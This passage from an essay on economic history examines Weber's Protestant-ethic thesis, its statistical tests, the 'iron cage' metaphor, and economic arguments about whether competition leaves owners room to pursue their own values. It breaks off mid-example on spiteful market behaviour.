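The historian Robert Brenner explained the origin of capitalism without appealing to a new ethic. In *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), he started from the outcome of struggles between lords and peasants at the end of the Middle Ages. English peasants had largely freed themselves from serfdom, so the lords could no longer force them to work. But the lords kept control of much of the land and came to let it in large farms at competitive rents. Tenants had to sell their crops to pay the rent, and they risked losing their farms if they could not match what other farmers would pay, so they had to specialise and improve the land. Many French peasants had a firmer hold on their plots and could feed themselves from them. They faced less of this pressure and tended to divide the land among their children.

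Ellen Meiksins Wood developed the argument in *The Origin of Capitalism* (1999). She criticised historians who treat the market as an opportunity that people will seize once the obstacles are gone. Medieval merchants had plenty of opportunities, and a trading city could grow rich without forcing the surrounding farmers to cut their costs. In her view, England was different because its farmers depended on the market and could not keep their land without competing.

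Weber's labourer helps to show why market dependence could have such large effects. A tenant whose rent rises is in the same position as a labourer whose piece rate falls, because each has to produce more to keep living as he is used to. Even a tenant with the traditional aim of keeping his father's farm and eating as his father did may have to farm in untraditional ways, such as by draining a field.

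Brenner and Wood must still explain why tenants improved their methods instead of eating less or working their families harder. They must also explain why landlords preferred the highest bidder to the family that had always farmed the land, which is already a fairly commercial way to think. And if every tenant farms in the old way, rents cannot rise above what the old methods will support, so somebody has to try a new method first. Their answer to this last problem is fairly strong, because among thousands of farmers who might lose their land, a few will experiment, and the others then have a reason to copy whatever works.

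Weber's explanation is necessary only if this ordinary variation was too small to start the process, and he did not show that it was. He must also explain why the old cloth merchants were vulnerable to the newcomer. Their customers were free to buy from the newcomer, and no guild or lord stopped him from underselling them. Without those conditions, his hard work would have earned him little. Belgium is also hard for Weber to explain, since it was overwhelmingly Catholic and one of the first countries on the Continent to industrialise.

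The sociologist Vivek Chibber makes a related argument about capitalism once it exists. Many social theorists hold that people act on their situation only as their culture interprets it, so an economic structure has no force of its own. In *The Class Matrix* (2022), Chibber accepts that workers and owners have to interpret their situation, but he argues that some interpretations would lose them their livelihood. A worker without property who decides that wage labour is beneath him will go hungry, and an owner who thinks profit unimportant will lose his firm. People therefore have strong reasons to adopt an outlook that suits their position, whatever culture they began with. Weber made a similar point when he wrote that capitalism educates the people it needs. He would have denied only that it could educate anyone before it existed. Chibber has to account for owners who stay in business even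 though their outlook loses them money.

### Statistical tests

Weber's figures came from the German state of Baden, where Protestant children were more likely than Catholic ones to attend schools that prepared them for technical and commercial work. Economists have since looked for better evidence. A simple comparison of Protestant and Catholic regions could mislead, because the regions that became Protestant may already have differed from the others.

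In *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), the economists Becker and Woessmann tried to get round this problem by using distance from Wittenberg, Luther's town. The Reformation spread outwards from there through the German lands, where local rulers chose their subjects' religion. In 1871, the share of Protestants in a Prussian county was on average 9.5 percentage points lower for every 100 km from Wittenberg. If distance affected later prosperity only through religion, they could use it to estimate religion's effect. (Economists call such a variable an *instrument*.) They checked that distance was unrelated to where cities, schools and universities stood before 1517.

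Using data for 452 counties, Becker and Woessmann estimated that an all-Protestant county would have a literacy rate 18.9 percentage points higher than an all-Catholic one and pay 0.59 marks more income tax per head. The average county paid about 2 marks. They attributed both differences to Luther's demand that everyone learn to read the Bible. When they subtracted their main estimate of what literacy added to income, the Protestant advantage fell from 0.59 to 0.12 marks, too little to distinguish from zero. This leaves little for a work ethic to explain, though they warned that their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect from it.

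In *Did Protestantism Promote Economic Prosperity via Higher Human Capital?*, Edwards (2017) rejected the literacy explanation. He argued that with a valid instrument, the estimated effect of Protestantism should not change when one subtracts the effect of literacy. Becker and Woessmann have a reasonable answer, since they meant their first figure to include Protestantism's effect through literacy. His other objection is harder to answer, because distance from Wittenberg also reflects geography, and Prussia's regions industrialised at different speeds for reasons unrelated to religion. Edwards re-estimated the effects for 334 counties, accounting for regional differences and using school enrolment in 1816 as an instrument for literacy. In these estimates, Protestantism raised literacy by only about 9 points. It had no detectable effect on income tax, but it was associated with higher pay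 for teachers and more work outside farming, and literacy did not explain either result.

Differences attributed to religion may also have been due to nationality. Kersting, Wohnsiedler and Wolf (2020), in *Weber Revisited*, found that income, savings and literacy in Prussia differed between Germans and Poles, but not between Protestants and Catholics. Most Poles were Catholic, and the paper suggests that discrimination against Poles produced the gap. Becker and Woessmann's results had held when they allowed for the mainly Polish-speaking provinces, but a province is a crude measure of who lived in each county. *Weber Revisited* also directly tested Weber's idea of a compulsion to save and rejected it.

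In *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, Cantoni (2015) followed the populations of 272 German cities from 1300 to 1900. City size is a rough measure of prosperity, but it is available for centuries that have no income statistics. After the Reformation, Protestant and Catholic cities grew at practically the same rate, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out any sizeable effect. In *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, Dittmar and Meisenzahl did find a difference between German cities, but they traced it to government. Cities that adopted the Reformation's new public institutions were at least 25 per cent larger by 1800 than similar cities that did not. Dittmar and Meisenzahl found that Protestant religion made no difference to growth once they controlled for those institutions.

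Most of this evidence concerns Lutherans, who made up 94 per cent of Prussia's Protestants in the early nineteenth century, while Weber's argument depends mainly on Calvinists. The Netherlands is therefore a better place to test it. *Borders of Belief* (Machielsen and De Vicq 2026), a work in progress presented in March 2026, compares Dutch municipalities on either side of a border the Pope drew between two archdioceses in 1559. The Church enforced Catholicism much more effectively south of this border, and in the nineteenth century the Protestant share still changed by about 30 percentage points at the border.

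Their evidence on prosperity generally favours the Protestant side, but depends on the method. When they allow for differences between provinces, Protestant municipalities clearly had more cars in 1920 and higher total taxes in 1889, while the estimate for income tax in 1910 is too uncertain to show a difference. The clearest result is that, on a scale of 12 occupational classes, Protestant sons moved 0.8 to 0.9 of a class further from their fathers' position than Catholic sons did, mostly upwards. Machielsen and De Vicq found no effect of Protestantism on savings or on the number of savings banks.

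So the idea that Protestants grew rich by saving more has failed when tested in both Prussia and the Netherlands. Weber could reply that these data come too late, because by his own account competition in the nineteenth century was already forcing Catholics and unbelievers to behave like Puritans, which would leave little difference to find. The reply has some force, but Weber himself used Baden's schools and Pietist factory workers as evidence from his own time. It also does not explain why Cantoni found no difference in the centuries before. Nobody has yet measured whether seventeenth-century Calvinists worked and saved differently from neighbours in the same trade, which is the evidence most needed to test the thesis.

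### If the religious explanation is wrong

Even if Calvinism had nothing to do with it and the young man in the cloth trade got his habits from an ambitious mother, the old merchants would still have lost their customers, because the customers cared about the price and quality of the cloth, not why he started early. Whether competition compels an owner today depends on what his rivals charge, whether his customers can leave him and how much profit he can give up before he has to close. The tests of the Protestant thesis measured none of these things, so a null result for German cities is not evidence about them. Weber himself separated the question of how capitalism began from the question of what sustains it now when he wrote that present-day capitalism does not depend on anyone's accepting the ethic.

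The dispute about capitalism's origins matters mainly for how far people's values could change the economy before competition constrained them. If Weber was right, a religious minority changed the economy because of its members' beliefs, at a time when competition did not yet force their neighbours to live the same way. English tenants' beliefs about work made much less difference if Brenner was right that they were already competing for their farms.

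## How capitalism outlives its founding belief in Weber's iron cage

Weber ended *The Protestant Ethic* by considering what happened to the new economy once its religious founders had gone. He argued that the Puritans' rules made people work hard and spend little, which made many of them rich, and rich people found the rules harder to keep. Weber noticed that the most genuine Puritans tended to be small tradesmen and farmers on their way up, while people who already had money, even among the Quakers, often dropped the old ideals. Medieval monasteries had also grown wealthy because their monks worked steadily and lived frugally. Discipline then slackened, and somebody had to reform the order.

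Weber quoted at length a passage in which John Wesley, the English preacher who founded Methodism in the eighteenth century, feared that no religious revival, including his own, could last long. Wesley reasoned that religion is bound to produce hard work and thrift, which produce riches, and that pride and love of the world grow with riches. He could hardly tell Methodists to be lazy or wasteful, so he told them to gain all they could, save all they could and give all they could. Giving might have protected a mill owner's soul, but it would have left him less to reinvest than a neighbour who only gained and saved.

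Weber thought that the religious movements generally had their full economic effect only after the enthusiasm had passed its peak. By then people still had the habit of work and a remarkably good conscience about making money, as long as they made it legally. Following the critic Edward Dowden, he illustrated the change with two English books. In John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* (1678), a solitary believer hurries through the market of Vanity on his way to heaven. The solitary figure in Daniel Defoe's *Robinson Crusoe* (1719) is an economic man who does some missionary work on the side.

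Habits can fade too, and rich families could leave business to live as landed nobles. Weber observed that middle-class fortunes everywhere tend to pass into the nobility, and that seventeenth-century English writers said Dutch capital was superior because new Dutch wealth did not regularly go into land. At that stage, a religious dislike of living like a lord could significantly affect how much money stayed in trade. Once competition is strong, it matters much less whether any particular family keeps its discipline. If the spinner's son prefers hunting, he sells the mill or lets it decline, and a neighbour who reinvests takes his customers. The ethic used to keep money in business, and now the replacement of owners like him does. A rich owner who sells in time can escape the pressure and live comfortably, but his workers do not have that option.

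### From a cloak to a casing

Near the end of the book, Weber wrote that "the Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." He argued that the modern economic order determines the lives of everyone born into it, not only of people in business, and may do so until the last ton of coal is burnt. He attributed to the Puritan minister Richard Baxter the view that care for worldly goods should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak that he can throw off at any moment. But fate, Weber wrote, had turned the cloak into a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel, which Parsons translated as an iron cage.

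Weber quotes Baxter as comparing the care for external goods to a thin cloak, but nobody has found the sentence in Baxter. Brühlmeier (2024), in *Das „stahlharte Gehäuse“*, traced the image to a passage in which Baxter advises readers to keep earthly things loose about them, like upper garments, so that they can lay them aside when they need to. A German translation of 1840, which Weber probably used, turned the garments into a cloak. Weber made the cloak thin and replaced "earthly things" with the care for external goods. Weber often used quotation marks for his own condensed version of an author's thought, so Brühlmeier does not accuse him of falsification.

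The discovery weakens the contrast between the free Puritan and his unfree descendants. Elsewhere Baxter compared the body to a cloak that the soul takes off, and Brühlmeier suggests that Weber's "at any moment" alludes to death. If so, the Puritan was ready to leave his goods behind when he died, but not necessarily to close his business while he lived. Brühlmeier also doubts that the Puritan ever had much choice. A man who thinks that idleness may be a sign of damnation is under considerable pressure to work, even without pressure from competitors.

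Parsons gave two accounts of how he chose the phrase "iron cage" for his translation. In 1975 he wrote that he did not remember being aware of Bunyan's use of the phrase when he was translating. Four years later he was fairly sure he had looked up *The Pilgrim's Progress* at the time. In Bunyan's story, a man sits sighing in an iron cage in a very dark room because he has sinned and believes God has denied him repentance.

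Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, argued that "shell" suits Weber's metaphor better than "cage". The metaphor begins with a cloak, and people do not wear cages. A prisoner knows he is in a cage, hates it, and would leave it much the same man as before, whereas a shell is part of the animal that lives in it. Weber's future inhabitants are quite pleased with themselves and believe they have reached a level of civilisation that nobody reached before. Weber called them "last men", Friedrich Nietzsche's name for people so comfortable and mediocre that they no longer want anything difficult. Parsons translated this as "last stage", which hid the allusion.

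Weber's last pages describe the system both constraining people and changing them. His statement that we are forced to work in a calling describes constraint, as with an owner who still wants to close at six but cannot. His self-satisfied specialists are people whom the system has changed, like an owner who no longer wants to close at six. The word "cage" suits constraint and "shell" suits change, so probably no single English word fits the whole passage.

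Baehr also thought the choice of steel was significant. Iron is an element, whereas people manufacture steel, and they have mass-produced it only since the 1850s. Steel can be flexible as well as hard. These qualities would suit an economic order that people made for themselves, but Baehr probably reads too much into one adjective. Brühlmeier points out that Weber had already used *stahlhart* in the same book to describe Puritan merchants, where it just means tough. In a 1917 essay that Brühlmeier also quotes, Weber called the casing *ehern*, a word for bronze or iron. This evidence doesn't affect Baehr's argument for the shell, which depends on the cloak and not on the metal.

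The chapter's clearest example of reshaping is the United States, where Weber considered capitalism most developed. He thought the pursuit of wealth there had lost its religious meaning and often had the character of sport. The Puritans would have disapproved, because they accepted sport as recreation that kept the body fit for work but condemned playing for enjoyment. A businessman who plays to win does not need pressure from rivals to make him reinvest, though he still needs rivals to compete against. Weber had travelled widely in the United States in 1904, but he presented the remark as an impression and named no businessman.

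The philosopher Karl Jaspers, who often visited Weber's house in Heidelberg, gave Weber's word "casing" another meaning. Brühlmeier counts 17 uses of it in all of Weber's work and over 150 in Jaspers's *Psychology of Worldviews* (1919). For Jaspers, a casing is a set of fixed principles and beliefs that gives a person security. The person can question it, break out of it and build another. Brühlmeier objects that Weber meant a condition of society, which Jaspers turned into a condition of the individual's mind. A mill owner who changes his mind about money can leave Jaspers's casing, but he still faces the same market price for yarn.

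### What holds the casing in place

Weber wrote that victorious capitalism "rests on mechanical foundations" and no longer needs the support of religious asceticism, but the phrase is vague. Brühlmeier shows that in 1905 Weber used the iron cage as an image of capitalism alone, and only later applied it to *bureaucracy*, meaning administration by trained officials with fixed duties, written rules and a chain of command. The cage therefore has at least three supports: competition, machinery and bureaucracy. They need separate treatment because an owner could be free of one and still be subject to the others.

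Competition is hard to resist partly because it is impersonal. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber called the market the most impersonal relationship people can enter into. Buyers and sellers in a pure market look at the goods and not at each other. He thought one could at least make moral demands on a slave's master, because master and slave have a personal relationship. But a mortgage bank's bondholders and the farmers who owe it money keep changing and need never meet, so it is difficult to say who owes kindness to whom.

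Weber called the position of workers and debtors under capitalism *masterless slavery*. Nobody owns them, but they have to accept the market's terms. He held that one can criticise this arrangement as an institution but can hardly criticise the individuals in it, because they must act as their situation requires or face ruin. He came close here to Marx's refusal to blame individual capitalists. The phrase is misleading, though, because a mill worker does have a master, who sets his hours and can dismiss him, and because the worker, unlike a slave, can leave.

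Weber's impersonal market is an *ideal type*, a deliberately simplified model to compare with real cases. *Max Weber on the Market's Impersonality and Ethic* argues that he seems to have applied it inconsistently, and that the trading he described fits a different model. His own examples support this. The young man in the cloth trade won customers by calling on them in person. In an essay on American Protestant sects, Weber told of a man in North Carolina who joined the Baptists because he was about to open a bank, and people would trust a banker whose congregation had examined his character. A good character is worth money where customers care who they are dealing with, but probably not very much in the cotton yarn trade, where buyers can judge the yarn by looking at it.

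Machinery would constrain people even if there were no competition. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, argued this against the anarchists in *On Authority* (1874), using the example of a cotton mill. Steam power drives the machines, so everyone has to work fixed hours, whoever owns the mill. Engels thought the machinery of a large factory was much more despotic than small employers had ever been. Machinery also constrains people who never enter a factory, because a large urban population that lives on machine-made goods cannot go back to spinning and weaving at home without becoming very poor.

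But although machinery requires regular hours, it doesn't require long ones, since a steam engine can stop at six as easily as at half past eight. The owner keeps it running because he has paid for machines that earn nothing while idle, and because rivals who run theirs longer can spread the cost over more yarn. An owner without rivals would still need everyone to arrive at the same time, but he could send them home earlier and accept a smaller profit.

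Weber argued in a 1917 series of articles on German politics, which Baehr quotes, that nobody can break a bureaucracy's rule once a society relies on its specialist officials for its most basic needs. He called a machine "congealed spirit", meaning human thought in a fixed form that people now have to serve, and he described a bureaucracy as a living machine of the same kind. He thought machines and bureaucracy were together building the casing of a future serfdom, in which people would submit as helplessly as the peasants of ancient Egypt.

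Something similar happens inside a large firm. An owner with 20 workers can give every order himself. With 2,000, he needs accountants, engineers and managers, who learned elsewhere how such a business should run and know more than he does about most of it. He can overrule them, but he first has to find out what they are doing.

Weber thought that this kind of organisation also changes the people in it. At a conference in Vienna, in remarks published as *Max Weber on Social Bureaucratization* (1909), he said that calculation was spreading down to the lowest level of every modern enterprise, making each worker a small cog in the machine and increasingly preparing him to feel like one and to ask only how he might become a bigger one. This goes further than the image of the shell because it explains how people are reshaped, through the prospect of promotion. But it is weak evidence that they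 are reshaped, since people also wanted better posts in royal courts and medieval cathedrals, and a clerk who hopes for promotion may have plenty of other interests that he does not mention at the office.

### Would the compulsion end with private ownership?

Marx expected the compulsion to reinvest to end when the people who worked in the mills and mines owned them in common and ran them to a plan. With no separate owners, nobody would have to undersell anyone. In the third volume of *Capital*, he wrote that people in any society must still struggle with nature to satisfy their wants, and that true freedom begins only outside that labour, so he placed his hopes in a shorter working day. But a society with common ownership could decide how much to reinvest, which competition largely prevents Marx's mill owner from doing.

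In a 1918 lecture to Austrian officers in Vienna, later published in English as *Socialism* (1967), Weber answered the socialist complaint that capitalism had separated workers from their tools. He replied that soldiers do not own their weapons either, nor officials their offices, nor scientists their laboratories. He argued that the separation came partly from modern technology and partly from the need for discipline, so a change of owner would not undo it. He told the officers that the dictatorship then advancing was that of officials, not workers.

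In his articles of 1917, Weber made the same argument from an existing case. The Prussian state already owned mines and railways, and in a passage that Baehr quotes, Weber asked whether the people who worked there lived appreciably differently from those in large private firms. He thought the state's workers were less free, because they had no other power to appeal to against their employer. Private and state bureaucracies can limit each other, but if the state took over everything, its officials would rule alone.

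Marx and Weber were partly describing different kinds of compulsion. Marx's coercive laws of competition make an owner cut costs and reinvest, while Weber's officials make a worker obey. Common ownership could in principle end the first compulsion without changing the second, in which case both men would have been right.

The Soviet Union's experience counts against Marx, because the pressure to reinvest survived the state's takeover of industry. Officials ran the factories, and the country reinvested a larger share of its output than most capitalist countries did. In 1931 Joseph Stalin told factory managers that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or they would crush it. Rivalry with other states now drove investment, as rivalry between mills had before. This would not have surprised Weber. Peter Lassman and Ronald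 Speirs, who edited his *Political Writings*, say he differed decisively from Marx in seeing no future utopia in which struggle between nations and classes would stop.

A Marxist can fairly answer that Soviet workers never controlled anything, and that Marx had not imagined socialism in one poor country among hostile ones. But the second point implies that a country can leave the competition only if its main rivals leave too, which is much harder to achieve than a revolution in one place.

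In his essay *Max Weber and Karl Marx* (1932), the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that both men were studying the same reversal, in which people build an economy to serve their needs and end up serving it. Marx called it *alienation*, because people's own products come to rule them as something foreign. Weber explained it by *rationalisation*, the spread of calculation and planned efficiency through the whole of life. Löwith thought that Weber only diagnosed the problem, while Marx also proposed a remedy. Löwy (2006), in *Marx, Weber and the Critique of Capitalism*, quotes Löwith as concluding that they agreed on what the problem was but judged it differently.

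Löwy describes Weber as fatalistic and resigned. Baehr accepts that Weber was troubled about the future but, following the sociologist Guenther Roth, reads the line about being forced to work in a calling as advice to be realistic. Weber wanted educated Germans to stop wishing industry away and to use it. Baehr's reading fits Weber's politics better and also fits his view that nobody knows who will live in the casing in future.

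### The openings Weber left

Weber wrote that the future might bring entirely new prophets, a great rebirth of old ideas, or a "mechanized petrification" in which people think themselves very important. According to Brühlmeier, he never chose among these possibilities.

If a new prophet taught owners of yarn mills to pay double wages, competitors who did not follow him could sell yarn for less. He would have to convert the whole trade at once, or persuade customers to pay more for yarn from believers. A political leader has an advantage over a prophet, because a law can bind owners who do not believe in it.

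Weber placed some hope in political leaders, mainly as a check on officials. In the articles of 1917 he argued for a strong German parliament, whose committees could question officials and whose debates would train politicians able to direct them. In a 1906 essay on Russia, which Baehr quotes, he warned that once the world was economically "sated", individuals might never win any liberty they had failed to win while the economy was still expanding and disorderly.

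Brühlmeier notes that Weber, in his later writings on religion, also allowed for a private escape through art and erotic love, preferably outside marriage. Anderson, in *Habitus and personality in the work of Max Weber*, finds a less dramatic possibility in Weber's work. Some kinds of organisation may push people to choose their own values and arrange their lives by them, which could let them escape the cage while still following capitalism's rules. They would escape only being reshaped by capitalism, since an owner who kept his own opinions would still have to run the mill until half past eight.

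### Imitation and justification

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations were still growing more alike, but that competition was no longer the main reason. Manufacturers install pollution controls because the law requires them, a firm that is unsure what to do copies one that seems successful, and managers who went to the same business schools tend to solve problems in the same way. DiMaggio and Powell thought these pressures often made organisations more similar without making them more efficient.

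If they are right, even an owner with a comfortable monopoly will probably end up with much the same departments and procedures as everybody else, which Marx's argument cannot explain. But he is less trapped than Marx's spinner. His bank may think him old-fashioned if he refuses to copy a fashionable system of reports, whereas an owner who sells yarn for less than it costs him will eventually have to close.

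The objection weakens Weber's 1905 argument more than his 1917 one, because by 1917 he already thought that officials and specialist training helped the market hold the casing together. A defender of Marx can add that DiMaggio and Powell's theory works best for schools, hospitals and public agencies, which rarely fail because a rival undercuts them. DiMaggio and Powell allowed that competition still matters where it is free and open. Two mills may also have identical organisation charts and pay very different wages, so this kind of similarity is little evidence of whether an owner can act on his principles.

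The sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello disputed Weber's claim that capitalism no longer needs moral support. In *Le nouvel esprit du capitalisme* (1999), they argued that wages are enough to bring people to work but not to make them committed to it. Firms especially need commitment from managers and engineers, who are hard to supervise closely. They need to hear that the work is exciting, offers them some security and serves the common good. Boltanski and Chiapello compared French management books of the 1960s with those of the early 1990s. The older books promised a secure career in a large, well-planned company, while the newer ones promised autonomy and a succession of interesting projects. They argued that this change was partly a response to the protesters of 1968, who had found work in large companies stifling.

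In the 1917 essay that called the casing *ehern*, Weber wrote that the ethic of occupational duty and honour had made the casing and also maintains it, as Brühlmeier notes. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that capitalism needs no such support, unless he meant that it still needs a work ethic, but no longer a religious one.

Boltanski and Chiapello's history fits this weaker claim. French firms changed their moral argument within thirty years and kept accumulating capital, so capitalism does not seem to depend on any particular justification. But the management books used as evidence here have the same weakness as Weber's sermons, since they record what their writers wanted managers to believe.

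If recruits care what their work is for, however, an owner's values can sometimes save him money. An engineer who believes in a firm's purpose may accept less pay than a rival would have to offer him, in which case the purpose does not put the owner at a competitive disadvantage. Only owners whose purposes appeal to engineers gain this advantage.

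## The reply that owners keep room for their own goals

Competition gives an owner no reason to drop a goal that helps him hire good engineers cheaply. A goal that costs him money is harder to keep, and economists have long disagreed about how many owners can afford one, and for how long.

An owner who earns a rent can most easily keep room for his own goals. Suppose a patent lets the spinner make yarn for 8d. a lb in a trade where everyone else's yarn costs 10d. and sells for 10½d. He could add a penny a lb to his costs for any reason he liked and still make three times his rivals' profit on each lb. Patents expire, but a famous name or a shortage of competitors can last for generations. Means (1983), in *Corporate Power in the Marketplace*, described how companies with only a few competitors set their prices. Managers estimate their costs and likely demand, guess what the other companies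 will do, and choose a price that they hold for some time, or they adopt a leading firm's price. A company with this discretion can often pass part of the cost of its owner's principles on to its customers.

An owner can take a rent in forms other than money. In 1935 the British economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", and Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, developed the idea into a theory. They assumed that people in business want ease, agreeable colleagues and their neighbours' respect as well as money, and that they take more of any of these when it costs them less. Suppose a railway could earn £80,000 a year but a regulator lets it keep only £60,000. Its owners can spend the other £20,000 on thick carpets and pleasant staff, or on a school, without giving up any money they could have kept. Alchian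 and Kessel thought that even a large unregulated company such as General Motors would behave somewhat like this, because large profits might provoke government action against it.

A monopolist with no limit on his profits gives up more money for a quiet life. If he is content with £60,000 from a business that could earn £80,000, somebody who would run it harder can offer him a price based on the higher figure. Such offers tend to transfer monopolies to people who want the money. But he can refuse, since he would only be forgoing money he has never had, which most people find easier than losing money they already have.

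He can refuse only if he controls the business. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that many large American companies had so many small shareholders that salaried managers, who owned very little, were effectively in charge. The managers therefore had considerable freedom, but the owners did not. A founder who wants to run a large company by his own values has to keep most of the votes, but he doesn't need most of the shares. If he holds 15 per cent of the shares, and each of his carries ten votes while everyone else's carries one, he has about 64 per cent of the votes. In *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* (1985), the economists Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn argued that some people accept a lower return in exchange for control because they enjoy what it lets them do. Their examples included newspapers and sports clubs, whose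 owners may care more about influencing opinion or winning a championship than about profit.

An owner who controls his company is protected from his investors, but he still depends on his customers. Even a founder with every vote has to sell his yarn at the market price, unless his customers share his values and will pay more. In the 1820s, some British households paid extra for East Indian sugar because enslaved people had not grown it. Similarly, the peacock's tail is a burden to the peacock but has survived natural selection because peahens like it. The forum post *Evolution & Freedom* uses this example to argue that people in a market economy also keep some choice over the future they create together. But much of that choice belongs to customers, who need some way of knowing what they are paying for. A weaver, for example, can't tell what time a mill closed by looking at its yarn.

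### Waiting to spend

An owner can also put off acting on his values. He can pay the same wages as his rivals, reinvest the same share of his profit, and plan to spend his fortune on a hospital when he is sixty. Until then, the plan doesn't raise his costs or slow his growth, so it gives his rivals no advantage, and his accounts will look just like those of Marx's personified capital.

Waiting works better for some values than for others. A town may be able to wait thirty years for a hospital, but waiting does not help the children now working at the owner's machines. If he thinks the working day is too long, he has to overwork people for thirty years before he can do anything about it. He may also die first and leave the money to a son who wants to spend it on something else, or come to enjoy reinvesting so much that he loses interest in the hospital.

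He faces a further difficulty if he wants to keep the mill. When he starts spending at sixty, his rivals will still be reinvesting, so he will begin to fall behind, just as he would have at thirty. He will have a larger lead to lose, but where larger mills make cheaper yarn, he will probably have to sell eventually, and the buyer will run the mill like any other. An owner who defers his own goals can therefore build a fortune to spend on them, but he is much less likely to be able to keep a business and run it according to them.

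### The argument from selection

A well-known economic argument suggests that what owners want may hardly matter for how a trade as a whole behaves. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads they picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Somebody who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be a day later, even though none of them had a good reason for choosing it.

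He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells an investigator that he has not changed the size of his workforce. The trade may still shift towards machinery through displacement alone, without any constraint or reshaping, because firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive.

Alchian thought that to survive, a firm has to make some profit in competition with its actual rivals, but not the greatest profit possible. He compared business to a race in which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Weber's cloth merchants did well at an easy pace until a more energetic competitor arrived. Luck can also keep a firm going. Following the mathematician Émile Borel, Alchian imagined two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each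 pair stopping when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a mill owner who closes early and prospers for forty years may run his mill well, or he may just have been lucky.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay. He argued that owners may decide by habit or by chance, but the businesses that happen to act as if they were maximising returns will prosper and expand. The others will lose resources and can survive only if somebody adds more from outside. He concluded that economists may therefore assume that firms maximise returns, whatever their owners intend. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that mainstream economists also treat Alchian's article as a defence of this assumption, although evolutionary economists admire it for different reasons. Friedman's exception for outside resources matters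 more here than it did to him, because it leaves some owners room for their own goals. For example, a man who has inherited a coalfield can use the income from it to support a model cotton mill for as long as the coal sells.

The economist Gary Becker examined racial prejudice, a value that many owners pay for. His book *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treated it as a taste. His later encyclopedia article, *Discrimination, Economic*, explained that he measured the strength of a prejudice by how much money a person would give up to avoid the people they disliked. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination* points out that if prejudice has lowered the wages of Black workers, an employer who insists on white workers pays more for the same productivity.

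Suppose the spinner will hire only English workers. He employs 40 of them at £50 a year, for his usual total of £2,000 (all figures here are invented). Most other owners in the district share his prejudice, so equally good Irish workers earn only £40. An owner willing to hire either group pays £1,600 for the same work and makes yarn for 9.6d. a lb instead of 10d. In the standard account, found in Open University teaching material, the higher profits attract more owners like him, the price falls and the prejudiced owners eventually have to close.

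They may not have to. If the price settles where the unprejudiced owners earn 9 per cent on their outlay, it will be a little under 10½d., and the prejudiced spinner will still make about £464 a year. That is less than 5 per cent on his £10,000, but he can live on it. Alchian and Kessel therefore thought that market pressure would not remove such a gap, just as it does not remove the gap in pay between pleasant and unpleasant jobs. But if the spinner had borrowed his £10,000 at 5 per cent, he would owe £500 a year in interest and lose money. An owner can give up the ordinary return on his own capital for the sake of his values, good or bad, but he has to pay that return to a lender if the capital is borrowed.

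Becker thought that discrimination could survive competition. If there are few Irish workers and enough unprejudiced owners, those owners will hire all the Irish workers and bid their wages up to £50. The prejudiced spinner then pays no more than anyone else, so his prejudice costs him nothing. If there are many Irish workers, some must work for prejudiced owners, who will hire them only at low wages. Becker acknowledged that discrimination had persisted, and sometimes flourished, in competitive economies such as the United States.

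### When the most profitable firm does not take over

Later economists examined whether Friedman's conclusion follows mathematically. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) surveys the results, beginning with Sidney Winter's work of 1964 and the book he wrote with Richard Nelson, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In Nelson and Winter's version, prices are fixed, every firm can use the same technology and firms grow only by reinvesting what they earn. Firms that maximise profit then grow fastest, and their share of the market approaches 100%, even though the other firms may still be growing.

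Friedman's conclusion follows under these assumptions, but they are demanding. Winter pointed out that selection will be weak where competition is weak, and that a firm which succeeds by accident has no method for others to copy. More profitable firms also have to grow faster, and they may not if their owners spend the profits. If prices stay fixed, an owner who earns 12 per cent on his capital by driving his workers hard, but spends half the profit on carriages, expands his mill by 6 per cent a year. A neighbour who treats his workers better, earns only 9 per cent and reinvests it all expands his by 9 per cent, and will eventually have the larger mill.

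In real trades, prices change as firms grow, and Nelson and Winter recognised that these price changes may alter which way of running a firm is most profitable. For example, mills that use a lot of coal may do well while there are few of them, but as they become more common they may drive up the price of coal and lose their advantage to mills that use more labour. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled a whole economy in which prices respond this way and firms can grow only out of their earnings. If the economy settles down, only profit-maximising firms remain. But it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

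In the same survey, Blume and Easley considered firms that can also raise money from investors. If those investors understand the firms perfectly and can insure against every risk, they will invest only in firms that maximise profit, so other firms never open. This is the strongest form of selection, but it affects only owners who need other people's money.

Market power creates another exception. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), showed that a firm with some power over prices can outlast profit-maximising rivals by behaving spitefully, which means accepting a loss in order to cause them a larger one. Suppose two mills supply a town (this example is not Schaffer's). Yarn costs 10d. a lb to make. Its price starts at 22d. a lb and falls by 1d. for every 1,000 lb that the two mills together sell in a week. When each sells 4,000 lb, the price is 14d. and each owner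 makes 16,000d. a week. Neither could make more by changing only his own output.

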